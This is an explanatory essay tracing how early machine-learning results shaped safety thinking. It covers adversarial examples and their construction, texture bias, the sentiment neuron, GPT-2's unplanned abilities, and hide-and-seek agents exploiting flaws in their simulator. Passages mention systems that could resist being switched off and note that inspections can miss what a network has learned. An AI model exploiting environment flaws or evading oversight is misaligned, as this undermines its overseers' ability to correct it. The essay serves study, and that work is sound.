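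One reason to think that fairness and long-term safety share a problem is that their failures arise in the same way. Engineers cannot write down everything they care about, so they train a system on a stand-in, such as agreement with labels. The system scores well and then does something they would have forbidden if they had thought of it. Everyone at Google would have agreed that the program must not call people gorillas, but that agreement had no effect on the program. A company that misses such an obvious rule will probably miss subtler ones, perhaps in a system whose mistakes nobody can undo. Some remedies also apply to both problems, such as models that people can understand and systems that request human input when their uncertainty is high.

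People who think the problems are separate can reply that Google never lost control of its system. A user complained, and the company removed a label. Writers on long-term risk worry about systems that people cannot correct, and even a completely fair system could resist being switched off. Word vectors are an even weaker parallel, because they pick up prejudice by modelling their text well. Many fairness disputes are also conflicts between people. If a bank wants to turn down certain applicants, a program that does exactly what the bank intends doesn't help those applicants, which is why Buolamwini and Gebru's mention of consent and redress matters.

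The case that social bias and AI safety share a problem is good where nobody wanted the outcome, as with Google Photos, and weak where the system faithfully copies what its owners or society already do. Even where the case is good, the two share only the difficulty of specifying and checking what people want. None of these systems turned out to have a dangerous ability unknown to its designers.

Christian's *The Alignment Problem* was an early book to connect social bias with AI safety. Its first chapter covers Alciné's photographs, Buolamwini's work and word vectors, and later chapters cover badly chosen rewards and machines that learn what people want. Christian treats all of these as ways a system can fail to do what people meant. The book came out just after the period covered here, so it is evidence of how the cases looked in hindsight, not of how safety researchers read them at the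 time.

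## Cues that people do not use: texture and adversarial examples

A person can recognize a horse tag, a hospital's marker or a gender stereotype once somebody points it out. Image networks also use cues that people rarely rely on, such as the texture of an animal's skin rather than its outline, and patterns too faint for people to see. These cues are harder for designers to foresee, because even a list of everything visible in the training pictures would leave out the faint patterns.

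### Adversarial examples and the meaning of single units

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually by a tiny amount, to make a model give a wrong answer. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture $x$ that a network $f$ classified correctly, picked a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

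$$\min_r \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1. The search works much like training, but it adjusts the picture instead of the weights. It requires no understanding of the network, whereas interpretability researchers later made misleading pictures by hand using activation atlases, which are maps of what a network responds to.

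They used this method to get AlexNet, an image network from 2012, to label varied photographs as ostriches. The average change over 64 pictures was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

Random changes reduce accuracy much less than deliberate ones. Noise that made handwritten digits hardly readable to people still left about half classified correctly, while deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Digits altered to fool one network also fooled a smaller one 20.3% of the time, although random noise 1.5 times as large never did. Some altered digits fooled networks trained on entirely separate examples, so they cannot just be accidents of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that networks have "intrinsic blind spots" connected to the data in a non-obvious way.

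In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues questioned a common way of finding out what a unit responds to, which was to collect the pictures that activate it most. They did this for single units and for random mixtures of units in the same layer. Both gave sets of pictures that seemed to belong together, such as digits with a rounded lower stroke. They concluded that the meaning lies in the activity of the whole layer rather than in individual units. They judged the sets by eye, so the evidence is fairly weak, but if they were right, examining every unit in turn might not reveal everything the network had learned.

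"Intriguing properties of neural networks" explains both findings by noting that training discovers a network's computation automatically, so the result can be hard to interpret and have counter-intuitive properties. This explanation, given at the time, comes close to the claim that networks contain things their designers did not foresee. However, the paper does not argue that designers could never have known, and it suggests adding adversarial examples to the training data as a remedy.

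A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause is that networks behave too much like linear functions. A simple linear score $w \cdot x$ shows why this matters. If an attacker moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score, the total rise is

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

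Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a picture has 150,000 pixel values, that every weight has size 0.01, and that the attacker changes each value by one brightness step in whichever direction raises the score. The score rises by about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.015. If this explanation is right, designers could have predicted the weakness from how they built the network, although apparently nobody had.

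### A cat with an elephant's skin

In their 2015 review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that the middle layers of an image network detect parts of familiar objects and later layers combine them. Many researchers shared this view, which implies that networks recognize things largely by shape. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019, first posted in November 2018), using pictures in which shape and texture indicated different objects.

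They made 1,280 such pictures with style transfer, a technique that repaints one image in the texture of another. One had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They used only shapes and textures that all four networks had classified correctly before the two were combined. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, with instructions that mentioned neither shape nor texture. The networks, which had been trained on ImageNet, classified the same pictures.

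| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The percentages leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture, which were common because many of the pictures were hard to recognize. Omitting them makes the exact figures less reliable, but the gap between people and networks is too large for that to explain.

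Geirhos and his co-authors suspected that networks relied on texture because texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most shapes, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures. To remove the texture cue, the researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The patch network's score fell to 10% on these. When shape and texture suggested different labels, a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% after training on the originals. It also performed better under many kinds of image distortion.

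*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* supports the view that the training data matter most. Networks trained on pictures with conflicting shapes and textures learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. Changing the architecture or the training objective had only small effects on texture bias.

Geirhos and colleagues mainly drew lessons about data and fragility. They also wrote that people and networks use fundamentally different strategies. This is a version of the lesson about wrong concepts, although people can see textures such as elephant skin too and just give them less weight. The result also supports the claim that designers cannot know what a network will learn, though Geirhos and colleagues did not argue this. Leading researchers had a definite expectation about what these networks contained, and it was largely wrong. Some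 researchers had noticed signs of this earlier, for example that networks recognize scrambled textures well and line drawings badly.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the altered pixels in adversarial examples carry real information about the right answer, in a form people cannot perceive. Most researchers had treated adversarial examples as a malfunction that better training would remove.

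They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. This describes the data, whether or not a particular network has learned the feature. For a task with two labels, $y = +1$ or $y = -1$, they then distinguish the following:

- A feature is $\rho$-useful if it is correlated with the label, that is, if $\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$.
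- A useful feature is $\gamma$-robust if it stays correlated with the label after an attacker makes the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each picture, that is, if $\mathbb{E}[\,\inf_{\delta} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,] \ge \gamma$ for some $\gamma > 0$.
- A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second for any $\gamma \ge 0$.

Suppose two features each have a correlation of 0.6 with the label. If an attacker can alter the pictures to lower the first feature's correlation by 0.1, it falls to 0.5 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower the second feature's correlation by 0.9, it falls to −0.3 and the feature points to the wrong answer. Ordinary training treats the two features alike because both reduce the error equally on unaltered pictures.

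Their main experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn from:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and alter it imperceptibly until the network classifies it as a frog.
3. Label the altered picture "frog", although people still see a dog.
4. Do this for every picture, always turning one class into the same other class.
5. Train a new network on these pictures alone, then test it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

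If the new network learned from what people can see, it would call dogs frogs and get almost every normal picture wrong. A second version used random new labels, so the visible content gave almost no information about them.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each class turned into another | 43.7% | 64.4% |

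CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The network that scored 43.7% was trained only on pictures that a person would consider mislabelled. It must have learned from the imperceptible changes to those pictures, even though their visible cues matched a different category from the label.

In roughly the reverse experiment, they started with a network made robust by adversarial training, which means training on pictures altered to be as misleading as possible. They built a set of pictures meant to preserve only the features that this network used. Another network trained on this set in the ordinary way resisted attacks fairly well. So some of the vulnerability comes from the data rather than the training method.

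This could also explain why adversarial examples carry over from one network to another. If different networks learn the same non-robust features, a change that reverses those features will mislead all of them. Ilyas and colleagues compared five kinds of network and found that those that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also the easiest to fool with examples made for another network.

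Ilyas and colleagues concluded that nobody should be surprised when a classifier uses features that people do not, since nothing in its training favors a tail or an ear over any other pattern that predicts the label. Like Taylor and colleagues on the tank story, they thought people could predict the kind of thing a network learns. They were more pessimistic about inspection, arguing that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network as long as networks rely on these features. Caruana had worried that nobody could read a neural network to find its dangerous patterns, and Ilyas and colleagues added that some of the patterns might mean nothing to a person who found them.

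### The debate in *Distill*

In August 2019 *Distill*, the interpretability journal, published six comments on the paper along with replies.

The most serious objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who made adversarial examples that contained no useful features. He looked for changes that pushed one network $f$ towards a wrong label $t$ while ten similar networks $f_i$ kept giving the true label $y$, by minimizing

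$$L(f, x, t) + \operatorname*{mean}_i L(f_i, x, y)$$

where $L$ is the error. These examples fooled the original network 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. With the standard attack, the second figure was 52.1%. When he repeated the experiment with mislabelled pictures, the new network got 2.5% of normal test pictures right, compared with 23.7% for the standard attack. It had learned what a person would have learned from those pictures, namely the wrong names for things.

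He also built a task that, in his view, had no non-robust features. The network had to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones when 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule could tolerate changes of 0.9 to every pixel, but a network trained until it had memorized even the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every picture after a change of 0.01. The same network had been robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from overfitting.

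In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never meant to rule out bugs. They claimed that fixing the bugs in a model would not be enough to get rid of adversarial examples. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer to other networks, and that a new network trained on them learned nothing useful, as their theory predicts.

Both sides seem to be right, and their two kinds of adversarial example match the two kinds of failure that D'Amour and colleagues later described. A non-robust feature, like tray colour in the apple shed, is in the data, where a designer can find it, while Nakkiran's bugs are specific to one trained copy of a network.

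Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, thought the mislabelled pictures were less remarkable than they seemed. He briefly trained a network to 63.1% test accuracy, then kept only the 18,768 training pictures it had misclassified, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures reached 49.7% on the normal test. He also had a digit-reading network label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might become an 8. A new network trained only on the clothes with these labels read 91% of real digits correctly. He thought the labels leak information about the network that produced them. Researchers call this distillation, in which one network learns from another's answers.

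Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restated their own hypothesis. If the first network tends to call anything on a green background a frog, the second network learns from those mistakes to associate green with frogs, which helps on normal pictures. They added that distillation alone doesn't explain why networks learned nothing useful from Nakkiran's pictures, since a network's answers had determined those labels too. This is a good reply, but Wallace's experiments show that a network can learn from labels that look absurd even when the pictures are unaltered.

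Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks objected that the hypothesis was a special case of what researchers on distribution shift already accepted, that models rely on superficial correlations in their data. In their view, an attacker who alters pictures is creating the worst possible shift. They cited a network that classified 50% of ImageNet correctly from pictures with only the finest detail left, which look plain grey to people. Its designers had trained it on such pictures, so the result shows that the finest detail contains useful information, but not how much an ordinary network relies on it. They also cited evidence that defending against tiny changes can make other problems worse. Adversarial training reduced one network's accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%.

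Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the result with grey pictures but disputed that people had generally understood this, since most researchers had expected better models to be less brittle. They agreed that researchers should study more kinds of change.

### How safety writers interpreted the results

On 22 August 2019, Shah devoted the highlights of his newsletter to the debate (issue 62, *Are adversarial examples caused by real but imperceptible features?*). He wrote that he believed the hypothesis because it explained both why adversarial examples exist and why they carry over between networks. He was more confident in it than Ilyas and colleagues were. He expected bugs like Nakkiran's to become rarer with large and varied datasets, but thought adversarial examples would persist because "the features that models use are not the ones that humans use".

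The lesson is that a network can do well on a task using alien concepts, meaning ones people don't share. A few issues later, Cody Wild, another of the newsletter's writers, took the similar view that models vulnerable to adversarial examples were wrong only relative to human perception, not in some absolute sense.

Shah strongly agreed with the outlook behind Gilmer and Hendrycks's comment but preferred the term "fragile correlation" to "superficial correlation", since these correlations are real and hold on the test set. Responding to another of the comments, he wrote that a network that avoids features fragile to tiny changes would probably use features that are fragile in some other way. This remark, which implies that removing one unwanted kind of feature leaves others in place, is the closest he came to the unforeseen-contents claim. But he did not conclude that designers cannot list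 what a network has learned, and he did not mention unknown abilities.

For Gilmer and Hendrycks, the lesson was that models are fragile. They wrote that researchers should expect models to exploit the many useful correlations in natural data, and they wanted harder and more diverse tests. They were concerned with whether a network would keep working when conditions changed, so they showed little interest in whether its concepts were alien.

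Hendrycks had taken a similar position the year before in *Alignment Newsletter #28* (October 2018). He was reviewing a paper in which Gilmer and others argued that much research on adversarial examples assumed unrealistic attackers. Real attackers can usually submit whatever picture they like, so they don't need to keep their changes invisible, and sometimes they can use an ordinary picture that the system already gets wrong. Gilmer and others also warned that defences which increase the error on normal pictures probably make systems less secure, because normal pictures are far more common. Hendrycks called it his favourite paper of the year because it countered media coverage and research labs' publicity that suggested "doom" from adversarial examples. He considered most work on tiny changes a simplified version of a more realistic problem.

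In late 2019 Hendrycks argued in the newsletter that the broader problem was tractable too. He pointed to networks trained on 100 million to 1 billion pictures, instead of ImageNet's 1 million or so, which did far better on several tests of robustness. Some safety researchers had speculated that more data and computing power could not make networks robust to distribution shift. On the hardest of the tests, accuracy rose to 60%, though he noted that 95% or more should be possible. He saw fragility as a real fault that the field could probably reduce with existing methods.

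These interpretations were not independent, because Hendrycks wrote for Shah's newsletter and Shah was reviewing a comment Hendrycks had co-written. Still, Shah focused more on what the networks had learned, and Hendrycks on how they performed.

The newsletter seems to have given the texture experiment little coverage. None of its 55 entries on adversarial examples discusses the paper, although it may have appeared under another heading. The subject came up indirectly two issues after the *Distill* debate, when Flo Dorner summarized a study of unaltered photographs that common networks misclassify. The researchers suspected that networks rely too much on colour, texture and background, but training on a version of ImageNet designed to discourage the use of texture helped only a little. Dorner, too, drew a lesson about fragility, taking this as evidence that image classifiers were still far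 from robust.

The forum essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* later made a clearer statement about not knowing what networks contain. It suggests that pictures constructed to fool a classifier matter because they show how little people understand the systems they build, though this is an interpretation in hindsight. Szegedy and colleagues had made a milder version of the point in 2013, but Shah and Hendrycks did not take it up in these reviews.

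### Newer models and later evidence

The texture result has held up only in part. Later researchers objected that pictures with conflicting cues force a choice between shape and texture and so cannot show how much a network depends on either. When they removed shape, texture or colour separately, they found that the older kind of network depended mostly on local shape, such as the outline of a small part. Modern training methods and architectures reduced this dependence considerably. The assumption that image networks simply recognize textures is therefore wrong, as was designers' earlier assumption that they recognize whole objects.

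There is also evidence that the features behind adversarial examples are less alien than Shah's phrase suggests. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed how a computer had labeled adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that subtle changes designed to mislead networks can influence people's judgments too. The effect is far weaker on people than on networks, so the two may differ more in degree than in kind.

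Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested non-robust features under several other kinds of training and found them much less useful than in ordinary classification. If this holds, non-robust features are not the general properties of pictures that Ilyas and colleagues' account might suggest. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that networks are vulnerable because they store more features than they have units, which makes the features interfere with one another. Its experiments used toy models and ResNet18, a small image network, so it is unclear how well the explanation applies to larger systems.

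Larger and more varied training data have not removed the problem. In 2021 Shah covered Stanislav Fort's tests of CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained on a large collection of captioned pictures. Fort altered a picture of a cat imperceptibly so that CLIP classified it as a dog. When he renamed the categories "kitty" and "hound", CLIP classified the same picture as a hound, so the change had affected something more general than one label. Shah saw this as further support for the view he had accepted in 2019.

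If someone stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP might classify the apple as an iPod. Shah speculated that CLIP might in some sense know that it was seeing a labeled apple, but that the way people posed the question kept it from showing this. Gwern Branwen then pointed him to demonstrations in which better-worded prompts greatly reduced the mistakes. Shah was treating an adversarial example as a possible failure to bring out what a network could do, an idea missing from his reviews of the 2019 debate.

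## Features and abilities that nobody trained for

Between 2017 and 2019, OpenAI published three discoveries of features and abilities that the training objectives did not specify. Researchers looked inside a network and found a neuron that tracked sentiment. They discovered GPT-2's abilities by giving it suitable prompts, and they learned the tricks of agents trained to play hide-and-seek by watching them play.

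GPT-2 is the most direct evidence about whether networks develop unforeseen abilities, because it is the only one of these examples that performed tasks other than the one it was trained on. The sentiment neuron was a feature inside a network, and the hide-and-seek agents were still playing the game their designers had chosen.

### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read each review one character at a time. After each character, it updated the values of 4,096 units, which summarised the text so far, and then gave a probability for every possible next character. Training took about a month and used no labels showing which reviews were favourable.

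The researchers then froze the network and used its units to classify other reviews as positive or negative. They applied logistic regression to the units' values at the end of each labelled review, as the pneumonia project had done with patients' findings. They also added a penalty on large weights that pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. The classifier used surprisingly few units, and one of them tracked sentiment almost by itself. Its value shifted sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous", and often again at the end of a sentence.

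On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, the classifier scored 91.8%, up from a previous best of 90.2%. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the blog post that announced the work, reports that it matched one earlier system with 11 labelled examples and the previous best with 232, while both of those systems had trained on 6,920. On longer film reviews from the website IMDB, a cut-off on the single unit gave 92.30% accuracy, and using all 4,096 units gave 92.88%.

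The network could also write reviews by repeatedly choosing a likely next character. It wrote praise ("Best hammock ever!") when the researchers held the unit's value at 1, and mostly complaints when they held it at −1. Some complaints still contained kind words, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones.

In the blog post, the researchers wrote that they were "very surprised that our model learned an interpretable feature". They believed the effect was a general property of certain large networks trained to predict what comes next, and suggested that a network trained to predict video might learn features for objects and scenes. They saw this as promising for unsupervised learning, or learning from data without labels. Neither the paper nor the post mentions safety. The researchers called the underlying phenomena "more mysterious than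 clear", but they wanted to understand them so that engineers could reliably get such good features again.

Radford and colleagues had set out to learn a representation that contained sentiment, and chose product reviews for that reason. But they did not expect to find sentiment so neatly in one unit, and they left the cause as an open question. They also thought the training data limited what a network would learn, and called it unrealistic to expect a network trained on novels to capture the exact sentiment of a review.

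### Deleting the neuron

Radford and colleagues concluded from the 0.58-point gap on the IMDB reviews that one neuron held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by training new classifiers with and without that neuron. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent on four collections of reviews.

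| Units available to the classifier | Stanford | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment neuron alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the neuron made little difference, and it slightly improved results on the Stanford sentences. Donnelly and Roegiest also tested 1,000 random groups of 100 units, which usually outperformed the neuron alone.

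Radford and colleagues had shown that the other units add little to the neuron, but this does not mean that those units contain little. They may contain the same information again, spread thinly. Suppose that a unit's values form a bell curve for positive reviews and another for negative ones, with averages $d$ standard deviations apart. If $m$ such units vary independently, the best way of combining them has an accuracy of

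$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{m}\,d}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With $d = 0.24$, one unit is right 55% of the time, hardly better than a coin, while 100 of them together are right 88% of the time. Real units overlap in what they track, so they would have to be somewhat better individually, but the example shows how a network could hold a concept twice, once in an obvious place and once in a form nobody would notice.

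Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs but not from the network, where it still influenced the other units as the network processed text. They therefore did not test how well the other units would track sentiment if the neuron had never been active. Their result also does not contradict the experiment with generated reviews, which is still good evidence that the neuron affects the text the network generates.

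They also found a more practical weakness. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of each Stanford sentence cut the full classifier's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%. The classifier used the units' values after the last character, so the end of the text had too much influence. When they averaged the values over the whole sentence instead, accuracy with the extra word was 89.13%.

Later work supported the finding that a network trained only to predict characters learned to track sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest found a similar neuron when they retrained the network, as did the chip maker Nvidia in a reproduction, although in both cases it had the opposite sign. As with the gender associations in word vectors, someone who had seen one such network could have made a good guess about the next. The idea that sentiment was in one place did not hold up. This matters for auditing because an inspector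 who found and removed the neuron would have left most of the information about sentiment in the network.

### What GPT-2 could do

People could ask GPT-2 to do a different task just by typing a request, which they couldn't do with the review network. GPT-2 was also much larger, with 1.5 billion weights. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained it to predict the next word in about 8 million web pages. To get pages of reasonable quality, they used those linked in Reddit posts with at least three points from other users.

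They had a reason to expect that this would teach the network other tasks. A system built for one task has to estimate $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$, but a general one has to estimate

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$$

Ordinary text can state a task, its input and its output. For example, a web page may say that a phrase is French, give the phrase and then translate it. A network that predicts the translation correctly has done some translating, even though its training treats those words like any others. "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" (2019) speculated that a large enough network would pick up such tasks because doing them improves its predictions. The paper then tested this without further training, which it called the zero-shot setting.

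| Task | What the researchers gave GPT-2 | GPT-2's score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | The passage and the conversation so far | 55 out of 100 | 89 for people |
| Working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | Each possible reading, to see which got the higher probability | 70.7% | 63.7% for the previous best system, over 92% for people |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | The passage without that word | 63.2% | 59.2% for the previous best system, over 95% for people |
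| Translating French into English | Some example pairs, then a new sentence | 11.5 out of 100 | 33.5 for the best system that learned without translated examples |
| Translating English into French | The same, in the other direction | 5 out of 100 | Slightly more for replacing words one at a time |
| Answering factual questions | Some example questions and answers, then a new question | 4.1% | 30% to 50% for systems that search documents |

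GPT-2 also wrote summaries when an article ended in "TL;DR:", but they barely beat three sentences picked at random.

Some of these abilities were less impressive than they look. GPT-2 often took a shortcut on "who" questions, answering with any name from the passage. But memorized test answers explain little of the results. When the researchers excluded every overlap with the training data from a test of predicting a passage's last word, accuracy fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

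GPT-2's score depended on how researchers tested it. It first got 52.7% on a test of predicting a sentence's last word, and most of its mistakes were words that could continue the sentence but not end it. When the researchers filtered very common words such as "the" out of its answers, its score rose by more than ten percentage points, although the network had not changed.

GPT-2's ability to translate French was the real surprise. The researchers had deliberately removed pages in other languages from its training data, and they later found only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text, or one part in 4,000. Other researchers who trained translation systems without translated examples had typically used about 500 times as much French. This is the best case from these years for the claim that networks develop unforeseen abilities, since GPT-2's designers had, if anything, tried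 to prevent this one. The case is still modest, because GPT-2 translated badly and the researchers suspected the ability strongly enough to test for it.

Radford and colleagues concluded that unsupervised learning of tasks was a promising area of research. GPT-2's scores without further training were only a baseline, they wrote, and it was "not clear where the ceiling is with finetuning", meaning extra training on a particular task. They planned to investigate this using standard benchmarks, and they treated it as a question of performance rather than danger.

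### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-2

OpenAI at first released only a small version of GPT-2, which caused days of argument online. Its stated reason was that people might misuse the model, not that the model might have hidden abilities. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam, all of which rely on GPT-2's most obvious ability, writing fluent text.

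In the announcement, OpenAI admitted that it could not foresee everything people would do with the model. It referred to malicious applications "we can't yet anticipate" and warned of "as-yet-unanticipated capabilities", meaning those of malicious actors who might combine fake text with fake images, audio and video. A reader today could mistake these phrases for an admission that OpenAI did not know what the model itself could do.

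An update in May 2019 comes closer to the second kind of ignorance. OpenAI had decided to release larger versions in stages, partly to give people time "to assess the properties of these models", which implies that it did not know them all. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* describes plans for its partners to study whether fake text fools people, how extremists might use the model, how to detect its output, and what biases it contained. Only the work on bias concerned the model's contents, and none of the studies was a search for unknown abilities. The main new evidence was again about misuse. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones from *The New York Times*.

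Dario Amodei, a prominent safety researcher and lead author on *Concrete Problems*, helped write both the GPT-2 paper and the announcement. Yet neither text presents the model's unplanned abilities as a safety problem in themselves.

### Shah and Alexander on GPT-2

Shah featured GPT-2 among the highlights of his newsletter. He was surprised how much came from only about ten times more data and a network ten times larger. He thought the results gave a lot of support to the hypothesis that unsupervised learning, with enough computing power and varied data, "can lead to generally capable AI systems". He also took them as some evidence that AI would pass the Turing test before it became generally intelligent. He left the debate about withholding the model to other sources.

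For more detail on his view, Shah pointed readers to *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence*, an essay by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander had laid some of the groundwork in an earlier post, *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019), which describes prediction as a general method that accounts for much of what the brain does. For example, people fill in the end of "I'm going to the restaurant to get a bite to" before consciously thinking about it. If prediction does that much in people, a machine that only predicts text might also do much more than write.

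After the essay appeared, a machine-learning researcher told Alexander that GPT-2 was still just a brute-force pattern matcher that blended up the internet. Alexander replied that people blend up their experience too, only more finely. His reply answers the suggestion that blending cannot be intelligent, but it leaves open how far GPT-2's kind of blending can go.

Shah and Alexander agreed about the direction of progress, but Shah was more interested in what the result implied about training future systems, and Alexander in what one system could be used for. In Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020), Alexander restated the essay's argument that GPT-2 was a general pattern recognizer whose inputs and outputs happened to be text. He wrote that anyone who could turn a problem into text could make the model do "all kinds of unexpected things".

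Alexander's examples are of abilities that GPT-2 gained from further training, though his claim sounds like the one about unforeseen abilities. Gwern Branwen had trained GPT-2 further on poems and on folk tunes in written notation. At Alexander's suggestion, Branwen's collaborator Shawn Presser then trained it on records of chess games, and within a week it could play. Alexander beat it, though not easily. It lost its queen because Alexander's weak opening resembled a standard one, and it gave the standard reply. A reader objected in the comments that GPT-2 had been trained to play chess, on more games than any person will ever see. The objection is fair, and Alexander himself did not know how impressed to be. GPT-2 had to be retrained to play chess, much as engineers retrain the apple network to grade tulips, whereas the French was there already.

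Some people on safety forums hoped that GPT-2's successors would help with safety. *Implications of GPT-2*, a forum post, imagines a later version that can write one side of a conversation well enough to pass the Turing test. Such a model could simulate a large number of safety researchers consulting one another, and they might solve the alignment problem. The post also welcomes the possibility that superintelligence could come from a system that does not automatically pursue a goal at all costs.

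### The hide-and-seek agents

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, September 2019) reported on agents that had learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, ramps and movable boxes. An agent could move, grab an object or lock it in place. At each moment the hiders scored 1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the reverse. The hiders had a head start, during which nobody scored. Apart from a penalty for straying too far, nothing else affected the score, so agents gained nothing from touching a box unless it helped them hide or seek.

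The two teams learned by playing against each other. Whenever one team found a better strategy, the other had a new problem to solve, and six strategies emerged one after another.

| Strategy | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run | Few |
| Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get over the walls of the shelter | About 100 million |
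| Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
| Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected no new strategies after the locked ramps, and the last two surprised them. OpenAI wrote in its blog post on the experiment that there were some strategies "we did not know our environment supported." An agent could ride a box because the simulator let it push itself along whether or not it was on the ground, and if it was holding the box underneath it, the box moved too.

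The researchers didn't know that their own simulator let agents ride boxes. Someone could have worked this out by reading its rules carefully enough, without knowing anything about the inside of a network. The agents also rode the boxes to pursue the goal they had been trained for. The discovery therefore resembles the circuit in *Concrete Problems* that was supposed to keep time but picked up a radio signal instead.

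Baker and colleagues, who trained agents to play hide-and-seek, expected that watching agents would stop being a practical way to judge them as simulations became more complex. They devised five tests, such as remembering how many boxes had gone behind a wall, and trained the agents further on each. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tests than the agents they were compared with. But they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder a little more slowly than agents with no earlier training, although they had built shelters in millions of games.

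OpenAI wrote that the agents clearly had a "latent skill" for moving objects precisely, but that a little training was not enough for them to use it elsewhere. The researchers suspected that the skill was tangled up with everything else the network had learned. A test that relied on such brief training would have missed an ability that anyone could see by watching a game. Baker and colleagues took the failure to transfer the skill as a reason to develop better ways of reusing skills, and did not discuss what else such a test might miss.

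The Alignment Newsletter filed the paper under "Other progress in AI" rather than under technical alignment. Shah's opinion was mainly about the computing power the method needed and whether recordings of people playing could help agents explore more efficiently. He also suggested that the agents might have forgotten their earlier strategies, since they only ever needed the latest one, and that this might explain why they learned new tasks slowly. He did not comment on the researchers' surprise or on the agents' use of flaws in the simulator.

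### Surprise read as promise

In all three cases the researchers were surprised and mostly concluded that their method was more powerful than expected. The pattern is real, but the evidence for it is weaker than three cases would suggest, because all three came from one company, Radford and Sutskever worked on both of the language models, and researchers usually write papers to report progress.

The conclusion was also sensible at the time. GPT-2 translated into French worse than a word-by-word substitution would, and a simulated seeker on a box could not hurt anyone. A researcher who had seen only these systems had little reason to worry about the abilities themselves, though GPT-2's French could have led someone to ask what else it might do that nobody had tried. "Promise" also describes OpenAI's reaction better than Shah's. Shah wrote about what the result made more likely but did not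 say whether he welcomed it, and evidence of a workable route to advanced AI is not simply good news to someone who worries about losing control of it.

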